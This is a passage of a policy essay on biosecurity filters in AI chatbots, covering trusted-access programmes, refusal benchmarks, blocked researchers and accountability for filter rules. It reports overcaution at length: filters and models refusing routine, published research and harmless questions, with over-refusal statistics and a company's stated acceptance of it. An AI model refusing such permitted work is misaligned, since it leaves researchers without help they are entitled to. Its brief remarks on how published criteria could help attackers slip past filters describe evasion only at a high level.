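Sharing the work this way makes sense because much of what makes a nuclear question dangerous is secret, and a company's staff can't know which details matter. An agency that looks after nuclear weapons does know, and it can describe warning signs without revealing the secrets behind them. In biology, most of the relevant knowledge is in published papers, so university scientists can judge a proposed rule as well as officials can.

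Anthropic's nuclear classifier scored much better in testing than OpenAI's reasoning monitor, but Anthropic used artificial prompts, while OpenAI deliberately chose difficult ones. Once in use, the nuclear classifier flagged some harmless conversations about Middle East news.

Civilian and military questions may also be easier to separate in nuclear physics than in biology. A student learning how a reactor works seldom needs the details of a bomb, but a vaccine researcher may need to grow the same virus as an attacker. The nuclear results are therefore a poor guide to how well a biology filter could work, even if an agency helped just as much.

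The rules stay private even when officials are involved. Someone whose question about the Middle East triggered the nuclear filter couldn't look up the indicators to see why. The officials' involvement still helps, because the criteria came from people with the right expertise and no product to sell.

### OpenAI's exemption for organisations

Both companies let some vetted users past their biology filters. OpenAI planned this from the start because its rules for the general public were deliberately cautious. Under its trusted access scheme, the model gives approved users detailed help with dual-use biology but still refuses to help with weaponization.

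OpenAI grants access to organisations. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a scheme for "select institutions" that already have service agreements, which can request an application from their account representative. In the same document, OpenAI acknowledges that its standard filters can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. Organisations without an existing agreement can also use its online form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. OpenAI has a separate application for GPT-Rosalind, its most capable system for biology.

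Applicants must prove their identity and their authority to act for their organisation, and show that the research fits the organisation's mission. The approved uses are broad and include vaccine development, public health work and supervised teaching. The organisation also needs ways to report misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person who oversees access. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse.

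OpenAI keeps most of the power in this arrangement:

- It can take any action that it thinks necessary for safety, security or its business "in its sole discretion", including ending access without a refund.
- It can change the terms by posting a new version online, and an organisation that keeps using the programme accepts them.
- The organisation has to cover OpenAI's costs if someone misuses its access in breach of the terms and a third party makes a claim.

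The programme's terms describe no appeal. Some discretion is reasonable, because OpenAI needs to be able to cut off access to something this dangerous quickly. But it could suspend a laboratory at once and still promise to explain the decision and review it afterwards. Even the US Treasury, which can freeze a person's property without warning, has to answer a request for removal from its sanctions list.

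### A virologist without an institution's account

In the forum thread, a user who describes themselves as a virologist in Taiwan says the scheme doesn't help them because they pay for a personal account, as their university has no budget for an institutional one. OpenAI's filter blocked their question about whether the acidity inside a cell changes while a virus reproduces there. The support chatbot kept telling them to set up an organisation's workspace and apply for trusted access, which they couldn't do.

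This looks like a low-risk question under OpenAI's published definitions, since it asks for a general fact about infected cells. The virologist thinks the filter reacted to the words "virus" and "replication". But in the system OpenAI described in 2025, a second monitor was supposed to judge the content of the answer. That monitor may have made a mistake, or the answer may have included laboratory detail the question didn't ask for, but a user who sees only the warning can't tell which.

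Others in the thread have the same problem. One, who says they are an immunology student in the United States, reports that they can't use the model for half of their work. They suggest that OpenAI vet individuals once a year using background checks, transcripts and published papers. The virologist proposes a similar process using institutional email addresses and identity cards.

OpenAI's preference for organisations has some justification. A university can supervise its staff and investigate misuse, and it remains if a researcher leaves. Checking papers and identity cards would establish who someone is, but not whether anyone oversees their laboratory. But the requirement is a poor test of trustworthiness because it separates researchers partly by their employer's budget. The virologist's better-funded colleagues abroad could get help with the same question.

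### Anthropic's verification programme

Anthropic's equivalent is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government. Approved users get safeguards designed for professional research, while the company's other filters stay on.

When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, only a set of American organisations could use the model, and the company was working with the US government to extend access at home and abroad. By the release of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic was inviting life-science researchers to apply, although it still described the users as vetted organisations. It hasn't explained in these announcements whether officials approve individual applicants or only advise on the rules. This matters most to scientists outside the US, who might depend on a foreign government for access to a research tool.

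Anthropic does verify individual scientists for a different purpose. In August 2026, it offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to researchers around the world. The head of a laboratory at an academic or non-profit institution has to prove their position and can then add the rest of the group. The Taiwanese virologist's laboratory might qualify. But passing this check doesn't loosen the filters, and Anthropic specified in the announcement that biologists and chemists will still be limited to Opus models. Anthropic can evidently confirm on a large scale that people run laboratories, but it doesn't treat that as sufficient evidence that they can be trusted with dual-use biology.

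A researcher whose question is refused has somewhat better options at Anthropic. Fable users see a notice that the model has switched, and the answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. They can rephrase the question, report a mistake or apply for verification. Opus has its own filters and might also refuse, but a basic question about acidity in infected cells would probably get an answer. The virologist wrote that OpenAI's policy was forcing them to switch to other AI services.

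## How often the filters err, and which errors come from lists

The hypothetical filter described earlier catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones, yet almost all of its everyday alarms are false. A laboratory test could easily hide this. The table compares a test containing equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests with the same million everyday requests:

| | Laboratory test | Everyday use |
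|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 100 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 100 | 999,900 |
| Correct alarms | 95 | 95 |
| False alarms | 1 | 9,999 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 99% | Under 1% |

For half of its alarms in everyday use to be correct, the filter could wrongly block only about one in 10,500 harmless requests. A test with a few hundred harmless prompts is much too small to show whether it is that accurate.

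Nobody outside the companies knows how many real requests are harmful, and the companies can't always tell either, as Anthropic's five biology cases showed. Public tests therefore use prompts that experts have sorted in advance. These tests can measure how often a model refuses each kind of prompt, but not what share of its refusals are correct in everyday use.

### Simple questions and working research

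Marshall and colleagues divided the 542 prompts in BioTIER into three sets:

| Set | Prompts | What it covers | What a model should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow range of the most dangerous topics | Refuse almost everyone |
| Biomedical dual-use | 149 | Research methods that someone could misuse | Refuse the public, answer verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Ordinary biology, and general facts about risky subjects | Always answer |

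They ran the prompts on 52 models between April and June 2026. On the first two sets, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the third set, most models answered more than 98% of the prompts. The main exceptions were Anthropic's strictest models. Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* calls the refusal of legitimate science a "minority failure mode" and says that most of these refusals concern subjects close to real danger. The detailed results mostly support this. Sonnet 4.6 consistently refused 23 of the 60 harmless prompts on such subjects (38%). But it also refused 10 of the 84 on ordinary subjects such as protein engineering (12%), which is still a lot for questions that nobody thinks are risky.

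The results are much worse for research tasks. For *BioSecBench-Refusal* (July 2026), 14 specialists wrote 61 "routine" tasks based on published studies and 46 fictional ones that conceal a hazard. The researchers tested 16 configurations, each a model plus the software that lets it work as an agent. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards. Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

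Most of these refusals came from the provider's filter, before the model began reasoning about the task. GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%.

The routine tasks were not meant to be free of risk, so the 74% is not a false-positive rate. One is a request for small proteins that attach to a cobra toxin, as in antivenom research. A developer might decide to limit some dual-use work of this kind to vetted users. But a developer that refuses it is being stricter than the journals that published the original studies. It is also hard to see why a developer would deliberately refuse published research more often than concealed hazards.

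The two benchmarks are compatible because they represent different users. Most of BioTIER's harmless prompts are short, general questions that a student might ask. The routine tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal are jobs for a working biologist, usually with data files attached, and a refusal at any step can end the job. In 2026, most models answered most of the students' questions, but professionals had much more trouble.

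In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle, a bioengineer who helped write BioSecBench-Refusal, describes his daily experience with these models as "one of frustration". *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, reports that its writer couldn't get Claude Fable 5 to interpret readings from NMR spectroscopy, a standard way of working out a molecule's structure. That was in early July, before Anthropic narrowed the model's biology filter.

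All of these error rates depend on somebody's policy about what a model should refuse. One prompt in BioTIER's dual-use set comes from a scientist who wants help answering a safety committee's concerns about a vaccine project. Under the benchmark's policy, a model open to the public should refuse, but another panel of experts might well want it to help. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes this caveat with its own result, describing BioTIER as a measure of refusal "under a specified policy for general users". Beam refused 64.6% of the prompts in the first two sets, ranking second among 13 models.

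### Surface wording or general strictness

BioSecBench-Refusal argues that the filters react to words such as "pathogen" instead of analysing the biology. Part of its evidence is a correlation of 0.91 (1 would be perfect) between how often each configuration refused routine tasks and how often it refused concealed hazards. The paper infers that the wording triggers refusals of both kinds of task.

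The correlation is weak evidence for this, because it would also appear if some systems were stricter than others. A strict examiner fails more essays, both good and bad, than a lenient one, whatever each is looking for. The 16 configurations also come from only ten models and four companies, and half use Claude, so a few companies' policies could produce most of the pattern.

BioTIER's results support this rival explanation. Marshall and colleagues found that a model's overall tendency to refuse accounted for 61% of the variation in refusals among the 52 models. Cautious models generally refused nearly everything that permissive ones refused, along with other requests.

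But strictness alone can't explain why the routine tasks led to more refusals than the hazardous ones. The wording of the routine tasks probably set off the filters. They were full of terms that a filter might flag, while the specialists who wrote the hazardous tasks avoided such terms. The comparison is good evidence that the filters miss hazards that aren't apparent from the wording. It is much weaker evidence of how often real users send requests like these, because the writers chose the wording to test the filters.

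The researchers also asked the agents to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of carrying it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok then rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the concealed hazards by their own reasoning, compared with 13% before. The researchers see this as an early sign that reasoning can find threats that filters miss. But GPT-5.5 also rejected 20% of the routine tasks this way, up from 4%, so some of the improvement may come from extra strictness.

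A better test keeps the task the same and changes only the organism or protein. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) does this with 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. In one set, the user asks for a molecule that attaches to a human protein in the first prompt, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the second, and a toxin from a common bacterium in the third. Across 19 models, refusals rose with the target's risk level. Since the task hardly changed, the models or their filters must have reacted to the target.

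This is the closest any of the three benchmarks comes to testing whether official lists cause refusals, but it doesn't settle the question. Weidener and colleagues put a target in the highest tier if it came from an organism on the select agent list, needed the highest level of laboratory containment, or was a toxin. A model that had never seen the list but had learned that such targets are dangerous would show the same pattern.

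BioTIER's tags for listed agents don't settle whether listed names cause refusals either. According to *Five Things*, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 98.9% of the tagged prompts and 95% of all the prompts it should have refused. If both figures cover the full published set, it refused about 92% of those without a tag. The difference could be a small effect of listed names, especially as more than half of the tagged prompts belong to the less dangerous dual-use set. It may instead come from the prompts' subjects, because much of what the strictest models missed concerned a single theme. Marshall and colleagues didn't tag the harmless prompts, so their results can't show whether a listed name makes a model refuse a harmless question.

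Models seem able to refuse dangerous requests reliably without refusing many harmless ones. The results page for Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench* compares how often nine models refused harmless design tasks. All nine reliably refused a separate set of clearly dangerous prompts, but Grok 4.20 refused 3% of the harmless tasks, while Kimi K2.6 refused 91%.

The 91% figure is not a reliable estimate of Kimi's error rate for biology in general. In BioTIER, the same model answered nearly all the harmless prompts and refused fewer than 30% of the dangerous ones. Perhaps Kimi responds very differently to protein design prompts than to other biology prompts, or perhaps the two teams used it through services with different filters or settings.

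### The hantavirus and Lassa cases

During a hantavirus outbreak in 2026, Claude's restrictions blocked CDC researchers who were working with information about pathogens, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. The outbreak involved Andes hantavirus on a Dutch cruise ship, and CDC was ending its response, according to 24 June reports cited by AJMC, a healthcare news site.

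The Next Web doesn't mention a list, and the US select agent list is an unlikely cause of the block. Andes virus, which CDC was fighting, is one of the four hantaviruses that the agency considered adding to that list and then left off, so a filter copied from it would not have included the virus. Andes virus is on the Australia Group's export control list, but there is no evidence that Anthropic used that list. A general rule about dangerous viruses would explain the block just as well.

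Unless they were blocked in the few days after Fable 5's launch, the researchers were probably using a different Claude model. Fable 5's launch filter blocked almost all biology, but Anthropic released the model on 9 June, withdrew it on 12 June and brought it back on 1 July, when the outbreak response was already ending.

The other case comes from Nigeria, where the government had called for vaccines after a resurgence of Lassa fever. A researcher there wanted to know how genetic differences between local strains should guide the design of a vaccine. The researcher says that ChatGPT and Claude both limited their explanations, that DeepSeek helped with the design, and that the laboratory is now ready to start on the vaccine.

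Lassa virus is on the US select agent list, so a borrowed list could have caused these refusals. But the researcher doesn't mention one, and a rule against detailed help with dangerous viruses would have had the same effect. Claude restricted work on one virus that is on the US list and another that isn't, as one would expect if the list made no difference. Two anecdotes can't establish that, but neither is evidence that a list was the cause.

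The Lassa case does show whom such errors can harm. People who study a disease often live where it spreads, and they may have fewer colleagues to ask and less chance of getting special access. This researcher lost little because another chatbot helped. That fits the BioTIER results, in which DeepSeek-V3.1 usually answered 379 of the 398 prompts that shouldn't be answered for the public under the benchmark's policy.

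### Four errors that a borrowed list can cause

A developer that borrows an official list can go wrong in four ways.

Outdated entries cause false positives. A developer that copied the select agent list in 2024 and never updated its copy would still restrict *Brucella*, which came off the list in January 2025. BioTIER seems to have avoided this error, because *Brucella* is not among its tagged agents.

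Missing entries cause false negatives. Some requests in BioSecBench-Refusal involve hazards they never name, and no list of names would catch those. Lists of known agents also leave out some that experts consider dangerous. Marshall and colleagues describe their tags as following both the US and the Australia Group lists, but their table of tagged agents has no hantavirus, so the table can't show how models treat hantaviruses as listed agents.

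One remedy is to also look for items similar to those listed. *Five Things* mentions a free tool from American University that compares substances with the chemical weapons control lists and also flags chemicals with similar structures. This would catch some unlisted weapons, but it would presumably also flag some harmless chemicals, since a small change in structure can greatly change what a chemical does.

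**Names that are too broad** cause false positives because they cover both the danger and the defence against it. In the cobra toxin task, for example, an antivenom researcher has to name the toxin, so a filter that matches the name flags work on an antidote as well as work on a poison. The toxin prompt in RefusalBench has the same problem, since a molecule that attaches to a toxin might neutralise it.

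False positives also occur when a developer copies the names from a law but leaves out its exceptions, such as those for vaccine strains or published research. The filter will then block things that the law permits, even if the list is current, complete and precise.

Many errors have nothing to do with lists. Fable 5, for example, wouldn't interpret NMR readings because a rule covered too broad a topic. Other errors come from bad matching, as when TransUnion's software confused people with similar names, or from a threshold that a developer deliberately set low.

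Researchers could use the *Brucella* decision as a natural experiment to test how much the lists matter. They could put matching harmless questions about *Brucella* and a similar bacterium that has never been on the list to models and filters from before and after January 2025. If refusals fell for *Brucella* after its removal but not for the other bacterium, that would be good evidence that developers use the list. If nothing changed, either developers don't use the list or they haven't updated their copies, and a published refusal specification could show which.

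### What the laws permit and a refusal removes

The rules behind the official lists regulate actions such as storing a virus, exporting a machine or paying a person. A chatbot mostly provides information, which these rules largely leave alone. If a developer turns the names into a blocklist, most of what it blocks will be legal:

| Rules | What they allow | What a refusal based on the name would remove |
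|---|---|---|
| US select agent rules | Reading and writing about any agent, and work with certain weakened strains | An explanation of how the Ebola vaccine works |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Use of many listed chemicals in industry, farming and medicine | Safety advice for a plastics manufacturer |
| US export controls | Sharing published information, and ordinary university teaching | A summary of a journal article |
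| US policy on dangerous research (2026) | Most purely computational work | Help with comparing virus genomes on a computer |
| US sanctions | Independent discussion of listed people | Background for a news article |

Exceptions include the ban on serving people on the US sanctions list and the licence requirement for some unpublished know-how. These limits depend on who receives the information or whether it is already public, and a filter can't determine either from the name of a virus or chemical.

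Some models already refuse to give the kind of information that these exemptions protect. In BioTIER, Sonnet 4.6 consistently refused five of the six harmless prompts on how pathogens evolve. It also refused four of the six on the history and politics of biological weapons, and three of the six on laboratory safety rules. A university lecturer can teach all three subjects without a licence. Marshall and colleagues also found that Anthropic's models were more likely than other developers' models to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones. This doesn't show that Anthropic took the names from an official list, because a developer can leave out a law's exemptions without having read the law.

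Developers shouldn't copy every exemption in the select agent rules. The rules exempt small amounts of certain toxins, which is sensible for a laboratory because an inspector can check how much is in the freezer. A chatbot shouldn't have the same exemption, because someone with instructions for making a small amount can repeat them to make more. The exemption for published information is a better model, although a chatbot can make scattered publications more useful to a beginner than the law accounts for.

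A sensible compromise would be to keep the exemptions for general explanation, teaching and history, and to judge practical help separately. BioTIER's third set roughly follows this approach.

### When one miss could be catastrophic

The best argument for blocking too much is that a miss could do far more harm than a false alarm, which is why OpenAI prefers recall. Anthropic makes a similar choice. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader there, said the company accepts "some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution", according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*.

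Suppose the developer of the hypothetical filter from the beginning of this section makes it stricter, so that it catches 99 of the 100 harmful requests instead of 95 but wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones instead of 1%. It now catches four more harmful requests and raises 9,999 more false alarms, or about 2,500 for each extra catch. If each false alarm wastes ten minutes, users lose about 417 hours for each additional harmful request stopped.

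Whether that is worth it depends on how likely the request was to lead to an attack, which nobody knows. Suppose an attack would kill a million people. If each harmful request has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to one, each extra catch saves one life on average, and very few people would object to spending 417 hours on that. If the chance is one in a billion, saving one life takes about 417,000 hours, or nearly 48 years of people's time, and the answer is much less clear.

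This uncertainty supports caution when a model is very capable, because the worst outcomes are so bad that even a small chance of them matters. But the calculation leaves out several things. A false alarm can do far more harm than a ten-minute delay if it holds up work on a vaccine or interrupts the response to an outbreak. People can die because of those delays, so safety is also a reason to avoid false alarms.

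The calculation also assumes that a blocked attacker gives up. SecureBio argues that even the most robust safeguards offer "little practical security" if capable models without them are freely available. It estimates that the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. This weakens the case for refusing things that an open model already does well, but not the case for guarding the newest abilities of the strongest models, because attackers can't get those abilities elsewhere for at least a few months.

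Developers can sometimes block more harmful prompts without blocking more harmless ones. When Marshall and colleagues retested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on BioTIER in July 2026, it refused 73.5% of the prompts it should refuse, up from 45.5% in May, and its answers to harmless prompts hardly changed. BioTIER's harmless prompts are mostly simple, so researchers may have noticed a change that the benchmark couldn't detect. Still, a developer that blocks a lot of harmless work should have to show that a better filter wouldn't have avoided this.

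The argument for caution is also stronger for some list errors than for others. It is strongest for missing entries, because a broad rule can catch dangers that nobody has listed yet. It can justify some coarse names, at least until a developer has a way to vet users. It is weak for lost exemptions when the information is a general explanation found in any textbook, since withholding it would barely slow an attacker. It is also weak for outdated entries. An old copy of a government list isn't evidence that *Brucella* is dangerous enough to restrict, though a developer may have its own evidence that it is.

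## Who should answer for a list used to refuse requests

Suppose a filter still refuses harmless questions about *Brucella* because its developer uses an old copy of the select agent list. If a user complained to both CDC and the developer, CDC would correctly say that the bacteria are no longer listed, and the developer might correctly say that it relied on an official list, but the filter would still refuse the questions.

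### A public list in private hands

Most of what made a public list accountable doesn't carry over when a developer adopts it. CDC and APHIS consulted the public about which agents laboratories should have to register, but not about which ones a chatbot may explain, so nobody had a chance to object to using the list that way.

A user whose request is refused can't do much through the agencies either. Anyone may comment on a proposed change to the list, but the agencies don't have to take chatbots into account. Suing them would probably fail, because a plaintiff in US federal court has to show that the defendant caused the harm, and here a private company chose to use the list to refuse requests.

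Sanctions cases suggest that complaints should go to whoever applies the list, since Sergio Ramirez and Yassin Kadi both had some success by doing this. The same should hold for AI, because only the developer can change its filter. An agency can still help by explaining what its list is unfit for, although TransUnion ignored such a warning from OFAC.

NTI's draft *Research Agenda for Safeguarding AI-Bio Capabilities* (2024) left open whether biological design tools should refuse whatever matches an export control list, at least as a baseline, or whether a more nuanced approach would work better. It also includes the question "who gets to decide?" in its discussion of limiting sensitive training data to legitimate users. So far, developers have mostly made these decisions themselves.

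### A dated copy or an automatic update

Governments borrow lists and standards too, and lawyers have long argued about how they should do it. When a US agency wants manufacturers to follow a technical standard, perhaps one written by a private organisation, it often names the standard in a rule instead of reprinting it. The law then treats the text as if the Federal Register had published it in full, which makes the standard binding. This is called incorporation by reference.

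One complaint is that people can't easily read the law they have to obey. The private organisations generally claim copyright and sell their standards. In the mid-2010s the standard for infant sling carriers cost about $50, and pipeline safety standards cost roughly $150 each. People who didn't want to pay had to go to a reading room in Washington. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises agencies on procedure, studied the practice and in 2011 recommended ways to handle access, updating and procedural requirements. Access is a bigger problem with AI filters, because the public can't even buy a developer's refusal specification.

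Updating involves a harder choice. A rule can adopt one dated edition of a standard, or adopt it "as amended", so that every later version takes effect automatically. US federal regulations forbid the second method, called dynamic incorporation, because it would let an outside body change binding law by editing its own document, with no public notice or comment. But this ban also lets rules become outdated, and a company may have to follow an old edition after the industry has moved to a better one. *Incorporation by Reference* (Bremer, 2013) examines these prohibitions and partial remedies, such as keeping standards in non-binding guidance or formally determining that another version is equivalent.

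No such ban applies to an AI developer, which may adopt either the select agent list as of a certain date or the list as amended. Automatic updating would have dropped *Brucella* on the day its removal took effect. When CDC moved Nipah virus into Tier 1, automatic updating would also have tightened any filter that treats that tier more strictly, although CDC was considering laboratory security and not students' questions. A developer using the Australia Group's list this way would have dropped the mouse virus without knowing why it was removed. In effect, the developer would be letting officials control part of its product when they may not know that it uses their list.

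Automatic updating also works only for filters that look names or sequences up in a table, and not for trained models such as ESM3-open.

A reasonable compromise is to adopt a dated version of the list and promise to review every later change within a fixed time. The 2024 changes to the select agent list, which included five removals, took effect 30 days after publication. That is long enough to decide whether the removals make sense for a chatbot. A developer could apply additions provisionally at once, since a missed hazard may do great harm. It could apply removals after 30 days unless it publishes its own reason for keeping the entry. Someone would have to review changes a few times a year, but this would keep the list current without adopting changes blindly.

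### Eight duties and their costs

Reviewing the source list is only one of the things that a developer could owe to the people it refuses. The main candidates are:

| Duty | What people would gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the criteria | They could tell whether a rule covers their question | Attackers can read the criteria too |
| Name the list version | Anyone could spot an outdated entry | Staff have to follow each source list |
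| Give reasons for a refusal | They could rephrase, appeal or apply for access | Each reason is a small clue for someone probing the filter |
| Date and record changes | Researchers could tell why results changed | The record would include embarrassing reversals |
| Report error rates | Outsiders could compare filters | Experts have to label samples of private conversations |
| Answer appeals by a deadline | Mistakes would not last indefinitely | Reviewers need scientific training |
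| Allow outside review | Someone with no product to sell would check the rules | Fees, and a risk of leaks |
| Make exceptions in outbreaks | People fighting a disease would keep access | Attackers might exploit the looser rules |

The obvious first steps are for a company to name the version of the list it uses and to date its changes. This takes little work and reveals little when the underlying list is already public. If a model starts answering many more harmless questions from one month to the next, as one Anthropic model did in SecureBio's tests in the autumn of 2026, a dated record would show whether the company had changed a rule.

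A developer can give useful reasons for a refusal without going into detail. In its message about taking special care with biology, OpenAI could also have named the category of the rule and said whether an official list was involved. It could still have withheld the exact passage that triggered the filter.

Error reports would need to give both recall and precision for each kind of content, measured on a sample of everyday traffic. This would reduce users' privacy, because somebody has to read blocked conversations to label them. A developer could limit the harm by using small samples and removing names.

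Appeals would be hard to staff at scale. The hypothetical filter used earlier raises about 10,000 false alarms per million requests. If one in 100 of those users appealed, and an expert took 15 minutes to review each appeal, the reviews would take 25 hours per million requests. A company with 100 million requests a day would need more than 300 full-time reviewers, many of whom would need to know some biology.

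An outbreak exception would need to take effect quickly. The 2002 law behind the select agent list lets the health secretary exempt a laboratory for 30 days during a public health emergency, with one extension. Anthropic took about eight weeks to narrow Fable 5's biology filter, so a developer can't count on rewriting a classifier that fast, but it can add people to a list of vetted users in a day. The practical approach is probably for developers to agree on an exception with public health agencies before an outbreak begins. The exception would loosen the rules for explanation, diagnosis and treatment, but not for requests to make the pathogen more dangerous.

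### What the law already requires

Laws in the EU, California and New York require large developers to disclose a lot about safety, but none requires them to publish a blocklist or explain a refusal.

The EU's AI Act comes closest for training data. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they selected and filtered their data, and give that documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. The public gets only a summary of the training content. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Under a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, companies send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, and publish summaries where needed to deal with severe risks. The AI Office could therefore learn much more about a filter than the people whose questions it blocks.

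California has two relevant laws, both in force since January 2026. One, on training data, requires developers of generative AI to post a general description of their datasets, including whether and why they cleaned or modified them. A developer that removed virology papers should arguably mention it there, but the law doesn't require it to publish the list of terms. The other, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that their models help someone make biological weapons. If they make an important change to the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. With each new model, they must also publish the general restrictions on its use and a way to contact the company.

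That partly covers three duties in the table (criteria, dated changes and a channel for complaints), but for company policy rather than individual rules. California's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in a substantially similar form. Export law has a similar exemption for published information, and a developer that copied California's exclusion would answer most textbook questions.

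New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's approach in requiring developers to publish a framework, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

Both states count only harm from dangerous models as a reportable incident, so if a filter blocked vaccine researchers for a month, the developer would have nothing to report. The state laws also may not last. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order telling advisers to work with Congress on a national AI framework that would override conflicting state laws, according to Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm.

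The EU's Digital Services Act requires social media platforms to give reasons when they remove or restrict a user's post, and all but the smallest must handle complaints. Users can then take the dispute to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide, though its decision isn't binding. These rules protect users' posts, so they don't clearly cover a chatbot's refusal to answer. But they show that companies with hundreds of millions of users can provide reasons and appeals with deadlines.

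### The Pathogen Data Board

Bloomfield and colleagues, who also devised the Biosecurity Data Levels, have made the most developed proposal for this kind of oversight. They want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board would decide which newly created pathogen data to restrict and how strictly.

A scientist would classify a project's data before collecting it, ideally with a simple tool from the board. An institutional or regional committee would then check the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The board would review the most worrying kinds of experiment itself, and a scientist who lost could appeal to a separate body. The design follows from four lessons that Bloomfield and colleagues draw from earlier oversight of research:

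- Rules should be clear enough that non-experts don't have to make subjective judgements.
- The arbiter should be neither hostile to scientists nor their funder.
- Scientists should have a guaranteed timeline and a way to appeal.
- The rules should bind everyone, including privately funded laboratories.

Committees at the National Institutes of Health decide who may see people's genetic data. They can take months, and some scientists have complained that their decisions seem arbitrary or aimed at unpopular research. Appealing is difficult or impossible. People who apply to an AI company for trusted access might face similar problems.

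The demand for a neutral arbiter is the one that applies best to refusals. At present the developer writes the rules, applies them and judges complaints about them, and some of the rules also protect its business. An outside body with no stake in sales or research grants would be more credible in each of these roles, even if it reached the same decisions.

Clear rules for research projects only partly work for chatbots. A scientist can usually say which virus family a project covers, what it will measure and how much data it will produce, but a chatbot user types a sentence, and the decision to refuse depends largely on what they want and how detailed the answer would be. Objective rules could work when a user uploads a file of virus sequences or laboratory measurements. For ordinary conversation, a developer would need worked examples and would still make some judgements that people dispute.

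Timelines and appeals don't transfer to single refusals, because a scientist classifies a dataset once, while a chatbot may refuse thousands of people in an hour. They do suit lasting decisions, such as rejecting an application for trusted access, suspending a laboratory or banning an account, and they suit complaints about a rule. If a thousand people object to the same block on protein design, one review can cover all their complaints. Anthropic corrected many false positives at once when it rewrote its rules in August 2026. If appeals worked this way, the daily appeals from the earlier calculation would mostly serve as evidence of which rules to review, and a few dozen experts might be enough.

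The board's rules would bind all scientists who create certain data, whereas rules on refusals would have to bind all developers, since a user whom one company refuses can ask another. Even then, they couldn't bind someone running an open model at home. The proposal avoids much of this difficulty by dealing only with data that nobody has released yet, but a chatbot's refusals mostly concern knowledge already in libraries.

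Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that NIH or its equivalents abroad could write the first rules if Congress is slow. For AI refusals, that would be a weaker substitute for legislation, because NIH can set conditions for the scientists it funds but has no comparable power over AI companies. NIH is also the kind of funder that Bloomfield and colleagues think shouldn't be the judge.

### Keeping the rules from attackers

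Developers object to publishing their rules mainly because it would help the people the rules are meant to stop. Someone who knew exactly what a filter blocks could plan requests that it would allow, without first sending suspicious messages that might alert the company. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of OpenAI's filters support this worry, since access to private material made weaknesses easier to find. A published rule also can't be made secret again if publishing it turns out to be a mistake.

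This is a strong argument for withholding thresholds, training examples and the exact wording of detailed rules, but a weak one for hiding which official lists a filter uses. The select agent list has been public for decades, and anyone planning an attack with Ebola virus will assume that AI companies watch for it. It is also a weak argument against publishing dates and error rates for broad categories.

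Secrecy also creates safety risks. A developer could lose an exemption for vaccine research without any user noticing, as Meta lost its guidance on discussing Abdullah Öcalan.

A confidential audit would deal with much of the rest. The auditor would see the full rules, the source and date of every borrowed entry, and a random sample of blocked requests with the names removed. The auditor would look for outdated entries, lost exemptions and harmless subjects that the filter blocks too often, then publish the findings without the details. The UK institute has already had this kind of access to OpenAI's policy, though the purpose was to find missed attacks.

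California's frontier AI law offers a model for the published part. A company may redact passages to protect public safety or trade secrets, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the full version for five years.

A company that picks and pays its own auditor can find a lenient one, so a regulator or an independent body should choose the auditor. An audit also wouldn't tell a particular user why a filter refused them. The developer would still have to give that user short reasons, much as OFAC can give a sanctioned person the unclassified part of the case.

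### Choosing whom to serve

Companies can also object that a chatbot is a private product. A publisher doesn't have to explain why it rejected a manuscript, and a user who dislikes one chatbot can try another. In the United States, this argument has a constitutional basis because a model's output may count as its developer's speech. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, warns that regulating the contents of the documents that set a model's values raises First Amendment problems. Disclosure requirements can raise them too. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit sided with the social media company X against part of a California law requiring platforms to report how they define categories such as hate speech.

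The objection is persuasive against a law dictating which biology questions developers answer, but less so against the duties in the table, most of which leave that choice to the company. A company required to state the date of a borrowed list would be disclosing a fact, not an opinion. Courts might still reject a broader requirement to publish the reasoning behind every rule, so lawmakers would be safer starting by requiring companies to disclose facts and give auditors confidential access.

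Governments could also attach conditions to things companies want. A health agency buying access to a model could insist on an outbreak exception and a deadline for appeals. No company has to sell to the agency, so this interferes much less with companies' freedom to choose.

Refused users such as the Lassa fever researcher do go elsewhere, which limits the harm to them. But a company that drives away legitimate biologists may send them to products with weaker safeguards, and it loses feedback that would have improved its own filter. A company worried about biological weapons therefore has its own reasons to treat refused scientists fairly.

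### Washington's power over models in 2026

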